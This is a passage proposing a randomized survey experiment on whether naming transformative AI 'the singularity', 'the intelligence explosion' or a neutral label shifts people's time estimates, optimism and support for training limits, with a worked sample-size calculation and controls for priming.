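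### A test of "singularity" against "intelligence explosion"

None of the experiments described here compared "singularity" with "intelligence explosion", or compared answers to the same poll question worded with "AGI" and with "superintelligence". A researcher could use the same methods to test either pair.

People would receive one of three names at random: "the singularity", "the intelligence explosion" or an arbitrary label such as "Event K". The arbitrary label would serve as a comparison, as "problem" did in Steen's experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that a plain substitute also changes how severe and vivid a sentence sounds, so the researcher should first check how people react to "Event K" by itself.

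Half of each group would see only the name. The other half would also see the same short description, for instance that AI systems take over most AI research and within two years become far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The description should avoid words such as "leap", "surge" and "runaway", which carry their own images.

Everyone would then estimate how long the change would take and how likely it is to leave people better off. They would also say whether anybody could steer it and whether they support a legal limit on training larger systems. If "explosion" produced shorter time estimates only among people who saw no description, those people would have been inferring a stronger claim from the name, and Good did make a stronger claim. If the gap remained when everybody had read that the change takes two years, the image itself would be influencing them.

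The test would need many participants. Suppose the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points on a question that divides people about equally, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. Six groups make about 9,400 people. At the dollar each that Thibodeau and Boroditsky paid in 2014, they would cost less than $10,000. Finding out whether the description shrinks the gap by five points would take about twice as many people, because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own error.

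The argument over neighbourhood watch shows why the researcher should decide before collecting any data how to classify each answer. The researcher should also record people's politics, their existing views on AI and whether they have heard the names before, ideally a week earlier, since questions just before the text could influence the answers. Steen and his colleagues dropped their opening questions from two experiments for that reason.

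A second round of questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted. To look for a gradual effect, the researcher could send people the same weekly summary of AI news for several months and change only the name. The researcher could also test Sandberg's worry that "Transcension" makes people feel helpless by adding it to the same study as a fourth name and asking whether ordinary people can influence what happens.
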